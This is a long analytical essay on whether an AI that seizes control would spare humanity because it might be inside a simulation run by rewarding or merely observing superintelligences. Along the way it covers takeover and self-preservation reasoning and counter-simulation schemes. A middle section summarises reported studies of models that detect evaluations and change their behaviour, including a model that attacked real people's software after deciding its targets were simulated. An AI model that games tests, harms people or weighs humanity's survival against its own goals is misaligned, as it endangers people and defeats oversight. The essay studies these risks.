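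The operators edit the wizards' thoughts to stop them from working any of this out. A wizard who tries to reason about the universe from first principles finds what looks like a mathematical proof that magic should exist. If someone notices a contradiction, the operators go back to an earlier moment and steer the thought elsewhere. The post's intended audience is a real superintelligence that has mapped everything mathematics allows and concluded that nobody above it is testing it. If someone could be tampering with its mathematics, it can't be certain of that conclusion. The hope is that it would give up a billionth of the universe because of the remaining doubt, which at 10²² stars would leave 10 trillion stars for the weak.

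One commenter objected that a powerful civilization has no reason to run karma tests once it has solved its own alignment problem. The reply was that such a civilization might still fear losing some other conflict completely. Testing weaker agents would give its stronger opponent a reason to wonder whether it was being tested too. By this logic, even a misaligned superintelligence could run karma tests. If it expects to meet older and larger rivals, it would want the strong to make a habit of sparing the weak. But the tests protect it only if those rivals believe such tests are common, and it can't show them its computers before they meet.

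Matolcsi raised a different problem in the comments, which he said applies to some extent to every proposal of this kind, including his own. An AI that wants to please unknown simulators has to guess whom they want it to treat kindly. The simulators might care about humans or octopuses, or they might be crystal people who don't want anyone to break rocks. The post's author answered that the AI should be kind to all weaker agents, since there is plenty of room. Matolcsi agreed that there is room for humans and mosquitoes, but not for everything that might count as an agent, or for all the agents that don't exist yet but that somebody might want to exist. If the AI can't even trust logic, it has little basis for ranking the possibilities. He would start with deals between nearby branches of history, some where humans won and others where AIs won, because each side can then guess what the other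 wants.

*Message to Any Future AI* describes a more ordinary motive. An AI that improves itself has to build successors, and one of them might turn against it. Turchin expects it to test each new version in a simulation first, hiding who really made it, and to switch off any version that betrays its apparent makers. A paperclip maximizer with no interest in humans would then have a practical reason to study how an AI treats its makers, because it is about to build an AI itself.

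This is perhaps the best reason to think that an indifferent operator would care about the makers' fate, but a paperclip maximizer mainly wants a successor that makes paperclips. A successor that shares that goal would pass the test even if it killed a planet of humans to make more paperclips, because its parent would have done the same. The parent would demand kindness to makers in general only if it couldn't check the successor's goals more directly. These tests would also be incentive simulations, because the parent switches off the versions that fail, so they give little evidence of what an observer does when it only wants to map its rivals.

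### Why an observer would hide its interest

An operator running karma tests can tamper with the minds it is testing, because it wants to reward kindness wherever it appears, but an observer has to avoid tampering because that would distort the behaviour it wants to measure.

An AI's suspicion that it is in a simulation can spoil the results in the same way. *Message to Any Future AI* argues that if the simulation is too obvious, the AI will only pretend to be benevolent. A real test of its morality therefore can't include proof that someone will punish it. Turchin compares this to the religious idea that the world contains enough evidence to make God possible but never enough to settle whether God exists, so belief still takes faith.

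The observer could overestimate mercy if some AIs spare humans only because they suspect a test. Suppose that 20% of young AIs would spare humans even if they were sure that nobody was watching. Suppose also that half of the AIs in the observer's simulations suspect a test, and that 60% of the would-be killers among these spare humans to pass it. The observer then sees 44% of its AIs spare humans. If only a tenth of the AIs in base reality suspect a test, about 25% of them spare humans. The observer's estimate would be 19 percentage points too high, and running more simulations wouldn't correct it.

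The observer can tolerate its simulated AIs suspecting that they are in a simulation only as much as real AIs would. It would also want to follow some of them for longer, since an AI that spares humans only because it might be in a simulation may change its mind once it feels sure that its world is real.

An observer that only wants information has no reason to reward AIs that spare their makers. If it tells the AIs about the reward, they may spare humans to get it, and the observer won't learn what they would have done otherwise. If it keeps the reward secret, the reward can't influence what they do, and the resources spent on it are wasted. The observer would need another motive, such as the reputation that Miller and Turchin describe, and a way to reward the AIs without distorting the experiment.

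The letter's requests face the same difficulty. Miller and Turchin would like the paperclip maximizer to make humans smarter, and they invite it to send them a discreet but unmistakable sign if it wants their help. A commenter pointed out that any such intervention must not invalidate whatever the simulation is meant to reveal about the real world. It would have to be historically insignificant and happen where science and journalism would never document it. Smarter humans would build a different AI from the one the observer wanted to study. The observer could avoid the problem by waiting until it had its results, or by making the changes in a separate copy, but neither would help the humans in the original simulation while the AI was deciding what to do with them.

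### Models that suspect a test

AI developers already have a small version of this problem. They test models for misbehavior in invented situations, and the models often suspect that the situations are invented. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs such tests on models before their public release. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of runs of one test. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its thoughts.

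A model can consider a possibility without believing it or acting on it, but there is evidence that models sometimes act on the possibility that they are being tested. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) conclude in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that this awareness has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment in which covert misbehaviour increased after researchers edited a model's reasoning to remove its recognition of a test.

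peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, reports a simpler experiment with a task that tempts models to cheat. One added line told the model that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring how agents behave. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate barely moved, from 57% to 53%. The result comes from a couple of days' work on one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

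In these two experiments, models behaved better when they thought someone was testing them. Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found the reverse in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, which compared how six models responded to warnings in a safety test and in similar situations from real programming work. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models mentioned being in a test in 57% to 84% of the test cases and 5% to 24% of the real ones.

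Hsu and Arnesen then told the models that they were in an evaluation, which made no significant difference. Telling them what the evaluation measured had a large effect, improving their performance if the description was correct and worsening it if not. The models' own guesses showed the same pattern. Models succeeded 61% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but 23% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, presumably because they took the warning for a trick. The test cases match the real ones only approximately, and six models is a small sample. But the finding may also explain peralice's result, since the added line disclosed both the benchmark and what it measured.

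If young AIs are similar, an observer can't assume that suspecting they are watched makes them look kinder than they are. An AI might spare the humans if it thinks its audience wants to see restraint, or kill them sooner than it otherwise would have if it thinks its audience wants to see efficiency. To correct for this, the observer would have to know what each AI believed its audience wanted.

An AI can also use the suspicion that it is in a simulation as an excuse to harm people. During one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, Claude Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in software belonging to real people who had nothing to do with the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation and found that the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also attacked in many cases where,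 if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. According to *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* in The Indian Express, the researchers repeatedly edited the model's notes to make clear that the target was a real person, and it attacked just as often. It never wrongly argued that a target was real.

A young AI that reasoned like this would be less careful with humans if it suspected it was in a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says that everything around it is simulated. The same advice would suit an observer, because an AI that kills people while telling itself they are fake might well have killed them even if it had believed they were real.

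Human testers struggle to keep up with the models they test, which limits the comparison between a model in a test and a young AI in a simulation. According to Infobae, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) warns that a setting realistic enough for one generation of models may look artificial to the next, because newer models notice inconsistent tool responses and obstacles that seem designed to provoke them. An observer would be far more capable than the young AI and could rewind the simulation whenever the AI noticed a flaw, so it might keep the AI's suspicion much closer to its natural level than any company can.

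Today's models also have a lot of information about their testers. Their training data includes writing about AI evaluations, and developers train them to behave in ways that humans approve of, so "be honest and don't cheat" is a sensible guess about what a tester wants to see. A young AI would have no such information about a superintelligence from another civilization. The experiments show that an AI's beliefs about its audience can change what it does, but not which audience a young AI would imagine, because every tester so far has been human.

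## How being observed changes the AI's decision

An AI that has just taken over its world could be in base reality, in a simulation that pays it for sparing humans, or in one where somebody only watches. A small model with invented numbers illustrates how these possibilities combine. Let B be the weight the AI gives to base reality, F the weight it gives to simulations that pay R planets for sparing humans, and O the weight it gives to observation simulations. Sparing humans costs c planets. If the AI values only planets outside any simulation, it bears that cost only in base reality, and it should spare humans when

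F × R > B × c.

The probability of being in an observation simulation, O, isn't in the formula because the AI can't gain or lose any planets it values there. If sparing humans loses it c = 1 in base reality and gains it R = 10 in a simulation that rewards sparing them, it spares them when such simulations are more than a tenth as likely as base reality, regardless of how likely observation simulations are.

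| Case | B | F | O | Gain from sparing | Loss from sparing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Observers added to everything else | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Observers in place of payers | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.895 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| AI also values simulated planets | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.5 | Up to 0.95 |

In the first case, the AI starts by considering only base reality and paying simulations, and finds them equally likely. It expects to gain 5 planets by sparing humans and to lose 0.5. Then it realizes that there are 18 observation simulations for every paying one. The probabilities of base reality and of a paying simulation, B and F, both fall from 0.5 to 0.05, so the expected gain and loss both shrink tenfold. With 198 observation simulations for every paying one, they would shrink tenfold again. The gain remains ten times the loss, so the AI still spares humans.

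In the second case, the AI has concluded from general arguments that there are nine simulations for every real takeover, but it doesn't know what they are for. It would spare humans if more than one in 90 of the simulations included a reward for doing so. It decides that superintelligences mostly run simulations for research and that only one in 180 includes a reward, so it uses up the Earth, even though it is still 90% sure that its world is simulated.

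The AI in the third case also wants planets inside simulations, so it now loses something by sparing humans in observation simulations too. (The figure of 10 planets it can win is after subtracting the simulated one it gives up.) The loss is 0.95 if the AI could have had full use of the planet in every observation simulation, but the observer may stop the run long before that. If the AI would have had time to get less than half of the planet's value, the loss falls below 0.5 and sparing humans is the better choice again. A paperclip maximizer that needs thousands of years to use up a planet would lose very little in a run that ends after a decade. An AI like Nelson's, which wants to finish one calculation, might be done within hours, so observers could change its decision.

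In *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case* (2024), Matolcsi applies the reasoning of the first case to his own life. He argues that he is probably in a short simulation run to find out how people think about simulations. It might end within the hour, perhaps with a thank-you message in the sky. But he wouldn't bet $100 on seeing the message, because if he won, the world would be about to end and the money would be worthless. He makes decisions as if he were in base reality, with a small allowance for simulations in which his actions have lasting effects.

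### What sparing humans would cost

One planet, or even ten, would probably be too small a reward for sparing Earth. The fastest way for an AI to expand might be to turn the whole Earth into a factory for space probes, which would make it uninhabitable, so sparing humanity could delay the AI's expansion. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that every year of delay puts three more galaxies permanently out of reach, because the universe is expanding.

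Three galaxies are only about one part in 5 billion of what the AI could reach. Expanding aliens might take more, but Matolcsi reasons that they must start at least 100 million light years away, or they would already have reached Earth. He concludes that the AI would lose at most one part in 100 million of its future resources by waiting a year. He proposes that the operators work out how much each AI expects to lose and give it considerably more. He thinks enough people care about their families' survival for humanity to devote a fraction of one part in 10 million of its resources to this.

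This is feasible if simulations that reward the AI are as likely as base reality, because the reward then only has to exceed the AI's loss. In the second case above, base reality is 20 times as likely, so the reward would have to exceed one part in 5 million, which is more than Matolcsi expects people to give.

The AI may also lose less than this by waiting. An AI that wants its successors to share its goals has to solve its own alignment problem, and it would be unwise to launch probes across the universe before solving it. If that takes years, the AI could build its factories on Mars in the meantime and lose very little. But an AI that cares much more about the near future than the distant future would lose a lot from even a short delay.

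An AI would give up far more by sparing people during the takeover itself. Suppose it expects to control 10²⁰ planets if it wins, and killing a large part of humanity would raise its chance of winning by one percentage point. Holding back would then lose it 10¹⁸ planets on average. Matolcsi accepts that his scheme can't offer a large enough reward to make up for this. He thinks an AI that wanted the reward probably wouldn't bomb Papua New Guinea for no reason, but it would bomb the United States if that brought it closer to power.

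In *Alignment by default*, an online discussion of whether an AI might spare us because it suspects a test, participants pointed out that an AI strong enough to quickly take complete control has little to fear from humans and could easily enforce a ban on building rival AIs. The greater its advantage, the smaller the reward it needs for sparing us.

### Whether the number of simulations matters

For an AI that wants as many planets as possible, a million simulations that each offer 10 planets are as good as one that offers 10 million. With a million simulations, the AI is almost certain to be in one but can win only 10 planets, while with one simulation it has an even chance of winning 10 million. Either way, its expected gain is 10 million times its expected loss. Its decision therefore depends on the total reward offered across all simulations for each real takeover.

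Soares argued that the number of simulations makes no difference. If an AI cares about the outside world, he said, it doesn't care how many of its copies are simulated and how many are real. If it instead cares about its copies' experiences, and gives more weight to experiences that more copies have, it would treat the offer as a kind of threat and ignore it, since humans would have no reason to make the offer to an AI that was sure to refuse. Matolcsi answered that he wants to make deals with paperclip maximizers and never threatens to destroy any paperclips.

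Soares's first point fits the model, in which observers have no effect on the AI's decision and those who reward it matter only through how much they give. Matolcsi agreed that an AI maximizing its expected planets would be indifferent between the two plans above. He would still run many simulations, because the first AI to take over may not reason so neatly, and one that thinks it is probably being tested may behave better than one offered a huge prize at lower odds.

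How much the survivors can offer also depends on how often humanity succeeds. Soares thinks the outcome may be nearly settled by now. If success required 75 more quantum events to go our way, each with even odds, the surviving branches of history would have a combined weight of about one in 4 × 10²². Even with 10²² stars to give, the survivors could offer the losing branches only about a quarter of a star. Matolcsi would start counting earlier, perhaps 200 years ago, because the civilizations making the offer don't have to be descended from people alive today. The AI should therefore ask how often a civilization roughly like ours succeeds from that point.

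Vladimir Nesov objected to counting copies at all in a comment on *Our Reality*. He argued that an exact simulation of your behaviour may be as irrelevant to you as a stranger you will never meet who is thinking about you. If a world contains many copies of a mind, they all make the same decision and together shape that one world, so it is a mistake to count the world once for every copy. On this view, the AI should consider how probable each possible world is and what its decision would do there, and can ignore the probability of being at a particular place within a world.

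Being observed can change the AI's decision when the AI doesn't know how many simulations exist. Suppose it considers two theories equally likely. In the first, there is one real takeover and no simulations. In the second, there is one real takeover, one simulation that rewards the AI for sparing humans, and 98 simulations run only for observation. If the AI counts worlds as Nesov recommends, it loses one planet by sparing humans under either theory and gains 10 under the second. The expected gain is 5 planets and the expected loss is 1, so it spares them.

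An AI that uses SIA, which favours theories with more observers like oneself, finds the same ratio of 5 to 1. But under SSA, which doesn't favour such theories, an AI that compares itself only with other young AIs sets B at 0.505 and F at 0.005. It expects to gain 0.05 and lose 0.505 by sparing humans, so it uses up the Earth. Without the 98 observation simulations, the same AI would set B at 0.75 and F at 0.25. It would then expect to gain 2.5 and lose 0.75 by sparing humans, so it would spare them.

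The first case in the table therefore assumes that the proportions of real, paying and observed takeovers are known, so that new observers dilute B and F equally. But here the observers exist only in the world with a payer, and under SSA they mostly dilute F.

Observers can also push an AI that uses SSA toward sparing humans. Suppose the AI is 95% confident in a theory with one real takeover and 99 observation simulations, and gives 5% to a theory with one real takeover and one paying simulation. If it counts worlds, it expects to gain 0.5 planets and lose 1 by sparing humans, so it should use up the Earth. Under SSA, it expects to gain 0.25 and lose about 0.03, so it spares them. The expected loss is small because, if the first theory is true, the AI is almost certainly in an observation simulation and has no real Earth to lose.

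The first pattern seems more likely. A universe full of powerful civilizations would probably contain both observers and civilizations that reward preservation, while a universe without powerful civilizations would contain neither. Observers would then tend to weaken the incentive to preserve humans for an AI that uses SSA.

The number of simulations matters even more to an AI built only to predict correctly what it will see. Matolcsi imagines humans asking an oracle, an AI built for honest prediction, whether their president will look back with approval on a war against some aliens. The oracle calculates that it is probably in one of millions of simulations of itself that take little compute to run, so it predicts whatever the simulators are likely to show it. A correct prediction is as good in a simulation as in base reality, so the oracle has no reason to discount the simulations, whereas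 a paperclip maximizer does because most of them contain no paperclips that it values.

### Causal and updateless AIs

A causal agent chooses an action based on what that action will cause. It can take part in Matolcsi's scheme only while it doesn't know whether it is in a simulation or in base reality. If it knew it was in base reality, it would see no benefit in sparing humans, since any reward would go to a different AI in a different world. An updateless agent would spare them anyway if that policy gives better results on average across all the worlds it cares about.

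A standard puzzle illustrates the difference. A hitchhiker is stranded in the desert without cash, and a driver who is good at predicting people will give a lift only to someone who will pay at the cash machine in town. Once they arrive, paying brings the hitchhiker no further benefit, so a causal hitchhiker wouldn't pay. The driver would foresee this and drive on. In the comments under Matolcsi's post, one participant accepted both that you have a reason to commit to paying when you are in the desert and that you would be better off keeping the money when you reach the cash machine. Another found it strange that an earlier self who knows less should want to overrule a later self who knows more.

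A causal AI that has spared humans could be tempted to stop once it feels sure that its world is real, so Matolcsi wants it to commit early to sparing them. An updateless AI wouldn't need that commitment.

*Alignment by default* suggests that even an ordinary AI might refuse to lower its estimate of the chance that it is in a simulation. Any AI released into the real world will find evidence that its world is real, so a tester would want to know whether the AI stays kind after finding such evidence. Even thinking about the question could be dangerous, because a tester could inspect those thoughts. But the AI has a reason to ignore the evidence only if someone will penalize it for changing its mind, and an observer would record the change without penalizing it.

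Matolcsi thinks the first AI to take over could well be a causal agent, partly because he believes many humans reason that way. A commenter disagreed, arguing that people's responses to threats show otherwise. Other commenters thought an AI with a better decision theory wouldn't need simulations. The successful humans would only have to predict accurately whether it spared its makers and then produce something it values, such as paperclips, in their own universe.

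Such a trade might fail because a young AI is bad at predicting its partners. Successful humans gain from keeping their side of the trade only if the young AI's decision depends on whether they will keep it. If the AI can't tell which civilizations will keep their side, none of them has a reason to, and an AI that understands this expects nothing from them.

A binding promise could solve this problem, but people today may not be able to bind their descendants. One commenter compared such a promise to a child's vow to spend all their future wealth on comic books, which the adult would ignore. Matolcsi replied that an adult would probably honour a vow to spend one part in 100 million of that wealth. Another commenter suggested that the AI would give the promise a 50% chance of being kept, which would halve F. In the first case in the table, the expected gain would then fall to 0.25 planets,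 which still exceeds the loss of 0.05. The AI would become indifferent only if the chance fell to 10%.

### What the observer concludes

So far, nothing the AI does in an observation simulation has made any difference outside it. Tallinn ends his talk with two reasons why people who think they are simulated should still behave as if they weren't. First, they control the results of the simulation, which the simulators presumably care about, so the people inside can influence the world outside. Second, some of their copies may be physical, and in a deterministic world those copies will do whatever the simulated ones do.

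The same applies to a young AI. If an observer sees it spare humans, the observer will expect a similar AI in base reality to spare them too. When the observer meets that AI or trades with it at a distance, it may offer better or worse terms as a result. Let g be the difference this makes to the real AI, in planets, with a positive number meaning that sparing humans improves the terms. The AI should then spare humans when

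F × R + B × g > B × c.

In the first case in the table, the AI spares humans unless g is below −9. In the second case, where observers had removed the incentive to spare them, a g of more than half a planet restores it. If nobody pays the AI at all, it spares humans only if g is larger than c.

The formula uses B instead of O because O would count the same benefit many times, even though the AI is much more likely to be in one of the observer's simulations than to be the AI that benefits. In the first case, there are 18 observation simulations for each real takeover. If the observer goes by their average, each contributes g/18. An AI with a 0.9 chance of being in one of them therefore expects to contribute 0.9 × g/18, or 0.05g, which equals B × g.

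That calculation works for a causal AI only if it values what the real AI gains. If it wants only paperclips it makes itself, it has no reason to improve another AI's reputation. If it turns out to be the real one, it won't believe that its decision affects a simulation elsewhere. An updateless AI would count the benefit either way, as long as the simulation predicts its behaviour accurately.

Some observers only want to know how common mercy is and can't tell which AI is which. Suppose every new AI gets an extra 0.2 planets for each percentage point of AIs that spare their makers. If a type that makes up 1% of all AIs spares humans, each of its members gives up one planet and gets back 0.2, while the other 99% of AIs get 0.2 without giving up anything. Sparing humans is then worthwhile only if the AIs expect many other types to decide as they do. If all of them did, each AI would gain 20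 planets for the one it gave up.

An observer may also have easier ways to judge an AI than simulating it. A neighbour that arrives in person can check whether the humans are still there, which gives the AI some reason to spare them even without simulations. Simulation adds most if the observer and the AI will never meet, or if the AI could fake the evidence.

The reputation term, g, could be larger than anything Matolcsi offers. If an AI expects to control 10²⁰ planets, and a good record improves its dealings with neighbours by one part in a billion billion, g is 100 planets. But the AI would lose 100 planets from a bad impression of the same size, so the reputation term favours mercy only if mercy makes a good impression.

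There are reasons to expect that an AI that might be observed would spare humans. A participant in *Alignment by default* suggested that alien superintelligences might consider any AI that wiped out its creators untrustworthy and kill it on sight. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, mentions that other powers, which could be aliens the AI meets or partners in an acausal trade, might compensate it for keeping humans alive.

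However, the AI's reason for showing mercy could spoil the good impression. An AI that gives up a planet because of simulators it has never seen might give up much more to others who make similar claims. One commenter under Matolcsi's post expects that causal AIs which respond to simulation arguments could lose everything they own this way. An observer that watched such an AI spare its makers would learn that the AI is easy to exploit, so g could be negative even if the observer has nothing against mercy.

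A positive g seems somewhat more likely when sparing humans requires giving up very little, because a tiny concession is poor evidence of weakness and killing everyone to avoid it looks needlessly hostile. But observers may not care about weakness or hostility. Turchin wrote in reply to Nesov that if he knew he was in a simulation run for some purpose, the only thing that would matter is what he wanted its owners to conclude. He added that he doesn't know what he should want if aliens run the simulation.

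### AIs that mainly want to survive

An extra planet is worth little to an AI that mainly wants to exist for as long as possible, so the operators Matolcsi describes offer it survival instead. They guarantee survival if it hands power to an aligned successor, and offer a 50% chance if it only spares humans and at most a 25% chance otherwise.

Suppose such an AI is certain to survive in base reality if it kills everyone, and 99.9% likely to survive if it spares humans, since they might still find a way to harm it. With B and F both at 0.05, sparing humans adds 0.0125 to its overall chance of survival and subtracts 0.00005. Even in the second case in the table, where the paperclip maximizer uses up the Earth, sparing humans adds 0.00125 and subtracts 0.0001, so this AI would still spare them.

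Handing over power is riskier because the successor might switch the AI off. Suppose the AI is 90% confident that the successor would protect it. In the first case, handing over power instead of merely sparing humans adds 0.025 to the AI's chance of survival and subtracts about 0.005, so it should hand over power. In the second case, doing so adds 0.0025 and subtracts about 0.01, so the AI should spare humans but keep control. As observers replaced payers, humanity would therefore lose its chance of regaining power well before it lost the Earth.

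Matolcsi notes that the AI may have another option, which is to conquer the universe, simulate its own youth many times and let all the copies live. It might then expect to be one of those copies, and so have less need of the human operators' guarantee. He doesn't know whether an AI would prefer this to handing over power. He expects it to spare humans in any case, because doing so takes few resources and improves its chances if humans are running the simulation.

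*Alignment by default* makes a more general version of the argument. If an AI would lose everything by failing a test of its kindness, even a few-in-a-billion chance that it is being tested should be enough for it to leave the Earth its sunlight, because it would give up so little by doing so. One participant agreed that the AI would spare us if it saw even a one in 100,000 chance that killing us would lead to disaster. But they put the probability that it would see such a chance at only about 3%, and most of that came from reasons other than a test. Another warned that when the numbers are this small, other tiny risks matter just as much, such as humans fighting back or a nearby supernova striking while the AI is still building.

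The formula leaves out one way that observers can affect an AI that wants to survive. If the observer stops each run once it knows what kind of AI has emerged, an AI inside can live longer by keeping the result uncertain. In the discussion under *Our Reality*, one participant suggested that humans could do this by temporarily pausing AI development, which would force the whole simulation to wait. A young AI could also put off deciding what to do with its makers. That would keep people alive for now, but only because killing them might make the observer lose interest. The delay could also lead an impatient observer to end the run.

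### AIs that ignore remote possibilities

All of this assumes that the AI acts on arguments about things it has never seen, but it might dismiss any request to give up a real planet for a hypothetical reward. Matolcsi guesses that an AI with this attitude wouldn't manage the complicated plot needed to take over the world. But he admits that some people are very shrewd at politics and deception and would still never take a simulation argument seriously. *Alignment by default* predicts that an AI resembling today's language models would be open to such reasoning, and suggests that developers may have some control over this through its design and training.

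Observers matter to an AI that dismisses small probabilities, even if they leave the ratio of F to B unchanged. Suppose the AI ignores any possibility less than 1% likely. If it thinks base reality and a simulation that rewards sparing humans are each 50% likely, it spares humans. Adding 198 observation simulations for each rewarding one lowers both probabilities to 0.5%. If the AI applied its rule consistently, it would ignore base reality too and have nothing left to decide. More probably, it would keep treating its world as real, ignore only the rewarding simulations, and use up the Earth.

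Matolcsi describes a similar failure that needs no fixed threshold. If the AI thinks of too many reasons why someone might simulate it, it may no longer see a successful humanity as an especially likely simulator, and may do what it already wanted to do. He considers this unlikely because he doubts that many other explanations are as probable as simulation by a successful humanity. Miller and Turchin present their paperclip maximizer as a more probable simulator.

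An AI could also care only about immediate rewards. OpenAI calls a model reward-seeking if it works out what its grader rewards and adjusts its behaviour accordingly, either because it values the approval or because approval helps it achieve something else. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) considers how a model that wants only reward on its current task would behave after its release, when nobody may be grading it. It could plausibly act as though it were still in training. Nothing such a model does in ungraded work affects its reward, just as nothing a paperclip maximizer does in an observation simulation affects the number of real paperclips. Even a small chance of being graded could therefore determine how the model behaves.

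The AI might imagine being graded by someone other than its developer. *Fitness-Seekers* credits Carlsmith with a speculative possibility: a short-sighted AI might believe it is in a simulation run by a future AI that has already taken over and designed the simulation to reward helping with the takeover. A less short-sighted AI might help because it expects future AIs to reward it afterwards. Distant rewards could therefore make a takeover more likely, before any question of sparing humans arises.

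Matolcsi's offer of 10 planets would not motivate a model whose only goal is a high score on its current task. To get it to spare humans, an operator would have to offer a high score instead, and the model would have to believe that the grader rewards sparing humans.

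## Competing simulators, counter-offers and threats

Matolcsi's successful humans would reward a young AI for sparing its makers, but another simulator might reward it for killing them. Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite, has the same weakness, which philosophers call the many-gods objection. For every god who rewards belief, a critic can imagine another who rewards disbelief, so the wager gives no reason to believe. Applied to AI, the objection is that for every simulator who rewards mercy we can imagine one who rewards killing, so the AI may as well do what it wanted to do anyway.

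The two cancel out only if they are about equally common and equally generous. Let K be the weight the AI gives to simulations that pay R planets for killing humans. The rule from the previous section then becomes

(F − K) × R > B × c,

where F is the weight of simulations that pay for mercy, B is the weight of base reality, and c is what the AI gives up by sparing humans. With F and B both at 0.05, R at 10 and c at 1, the AI spares humans as long as K is below 0.045. Simulators who reward killing would have to be nine-tenths as common as those who reward mercy. But if the humans' offer only just beats the loss, far fewer are enough. With F at 0.006, the AI expects to gain 0.06 and lose 0.05, and a K of 0.001 wipes out the difference.

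Both kinds of simulator are conceivable, but the motive for rewarding an AI that spares humans is much clearer than the motive for rewarding one that kills them. Evolved beings usually want to survive, and some of those who got through the danger themselves might spend resources to help others through it. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt considers whether distant powers might want an AI to kill or harm humans, a single powerless group, and the only mechanism he names is a threat against someone who cares about them. He puts the chance that AIs would actively want to kill most people, for any reason including quirks of their training, at about 8%.

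An operator who wants humans dead also has little reason to offer a reward, because an indifferent AI will use up the Earth without one. The operator would need to offer a reward only if someone else were already rewarding mercy. One kind of test could accidentally reward killing. If an operator ran a thousand AIs and gave a prize only to the one that launched its first space probe soonest, a month's delay to spare humans could lose an AI the prize. But few purposes seem to call for such a contest, and it's hard to believe that such contests add up to nine-tenths of the offers for mercy.

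### Are observers the rival that Matolcsi missed?

One danger, which Matolcsi considers unlikely, is that the AI thinks of so many possible simulators that a successful humanity no longer stands out. The AI might then obey whichever simulator seems most likely. Matolcsi reasons that the chance of the simulators being friendly to humans should be at least as high as the chance that humanity, rather than a misaligned AI, conquers the universe.

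This holds only if both kinds of winner run about as many simulations. Suppose humans keep control in 20 of 100 civilizations and misaligned AIs win in the other 80. If every winner runs two simulations of a takeover, 20% of the simulations are friendly. If each misaligned winner instead runs 20 to study its rivals, while human winners still run two, the friendly share falls to 2.4%. Observation simulations are therefore a serious alternative to Matolcsi's explanation of why anyone would simulate the Earth.

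But the observers aren't making a rival offer. In both cases there are 40 friendly simulations and 80 real takeovers. If every AI spares its makers, the AIs give up 80 planets and receive 400. An AI that weighs its gains and losses accepts the deal however many observers there are. An AI that considers only who is most likely to be simulating it concludes that it is an observer who doesn't care whether the AI spares its makers, so the AI uses up the Earth.

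### A victorious AI that simulates its own past

A misaligned AI could also run simulations to defeat the humans' offer, as Lucius Bushnaq argued in the comments under *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*. In his scenario, the AI wipes out humanity and then simulates many societies that are about to build AI, with just enough detail to fool a young AI. A young AI that foresees this will expect to be in one of these simulations, where nobody minds if it pursues its goals.

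Let p be humanity's chance of winning, and suppose that humans run s simulations if they do. The AI wants its younger self to think that the chance of being in a human simulation is only p′. Bushnaq calculated that it needs about

s × p / p′

simulations. For example, if humans have a 1% chance of winning and would run 1,000 simulations, their simulations have an average weight of 10. A victorious AI that runs 10,000 gives its own simulations a weight of 9,900. The young AI then puts the chance of being in a human simulation at about one in a thousand, which is p′. The AI can afford this easily, since it wins 99 times out of 100 and the simulations can be short and crude.

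*Message to Any Future AI* calls this kind of contest a "measure war", where measure is the weight of a situation among all those an observer might be in. Nelson's proposal would win by testing every possible young rogue AI, but Bushnaq's AI would then regain the advantage by running more simulations than the humans do.

But if the AI gives no rewards in its simulations, they are just observation simulations. For a paperclip maximizer that values only planets outside simulations, they reduce F and B by the same factor and do not change its decision. They could even backfire under SSA, where a theory does not become more likely by containing more observers. In the example, an AI that compares itself only with other young AIs gives the human simulations a weight of 0.01 with or without the 10,000 extra simulations. Without them, it gives base reality a weight of 0.99, so by sparing humans it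 expects to gain 0.1 planets and lose 0.99. With them, the weight of base reality falls to about 0.0001, so it expects to lose only about 0.0001 planets and still gain 0.1. This favors sparing humans, which is the opposite of what the AI's older self intended.

Matolcsi replied that the victorious AI would spend the most on rewarding the AIs in the simulations, since it would have to outbid humanity. If humans and the AI are equally likely to win and humans offer 10 planets for sparing the Earth, the AI would have to offer its younger self more than nine planets to refuse, and would get one planet in return. Some humans would give up far more than a planet to save the Earth, but an AI that values every planet equally wouldn't make that trade.

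The payment has another problem if the older and younger AIs want the same thing. A paperclip maximizer can give nine planets to a simulated copy of itself at no loss, because the copy will fill them with paperclips, but the copy also gains nothing, since the planets would have become paperclips anyway.

Counter-simulation works better on an AI that mainly wants to survive, because a victorious AI can keep a copy of it running on a small server. In Matolcsi's example, the humans' simulations give the AI a 50% chance of survival if it spares humans and 25% otherwise. If the victorious AI keeps every copy that kills its makers and deletes every copy that spares them, it can cancel this offer with only a quarter as many simulations as the humans run. The humans could respond by guaranteeing survival to AIs that spare people and refusing it to all others, and the victorious AI would then need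 four times as many simulations as before. However, refusing survival to all other AIs would look much more like a threat.

A victorious AI also probably wouldn't run such simulations. Its younger self would already have made its decision, so an AI that uses causal decision theory would gain nothing by simulating it. An updateless AI might still do so if that was part of the best policy to have chosen in advance. But Bushnaq doubts that the number of simulations would sway an AI with a good decision theory, which would consider only humanity's chance of winning and how many paperclips humans would make if they won.

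Bushnaq compares the situation to a quarrel over a chocolate pie. If Alice would win a fight for the pie with probability 1 − p, Bob may be able to negotiate for a slice roughly proportional to p. Simulating Alice doesn't make his slice bigger. Likewise, if humanity's slice is only enough to keep people alive for a year, simulation won't extend that. Bushnaq didn't claim to know whether people would get an hour, a year or a billion years.

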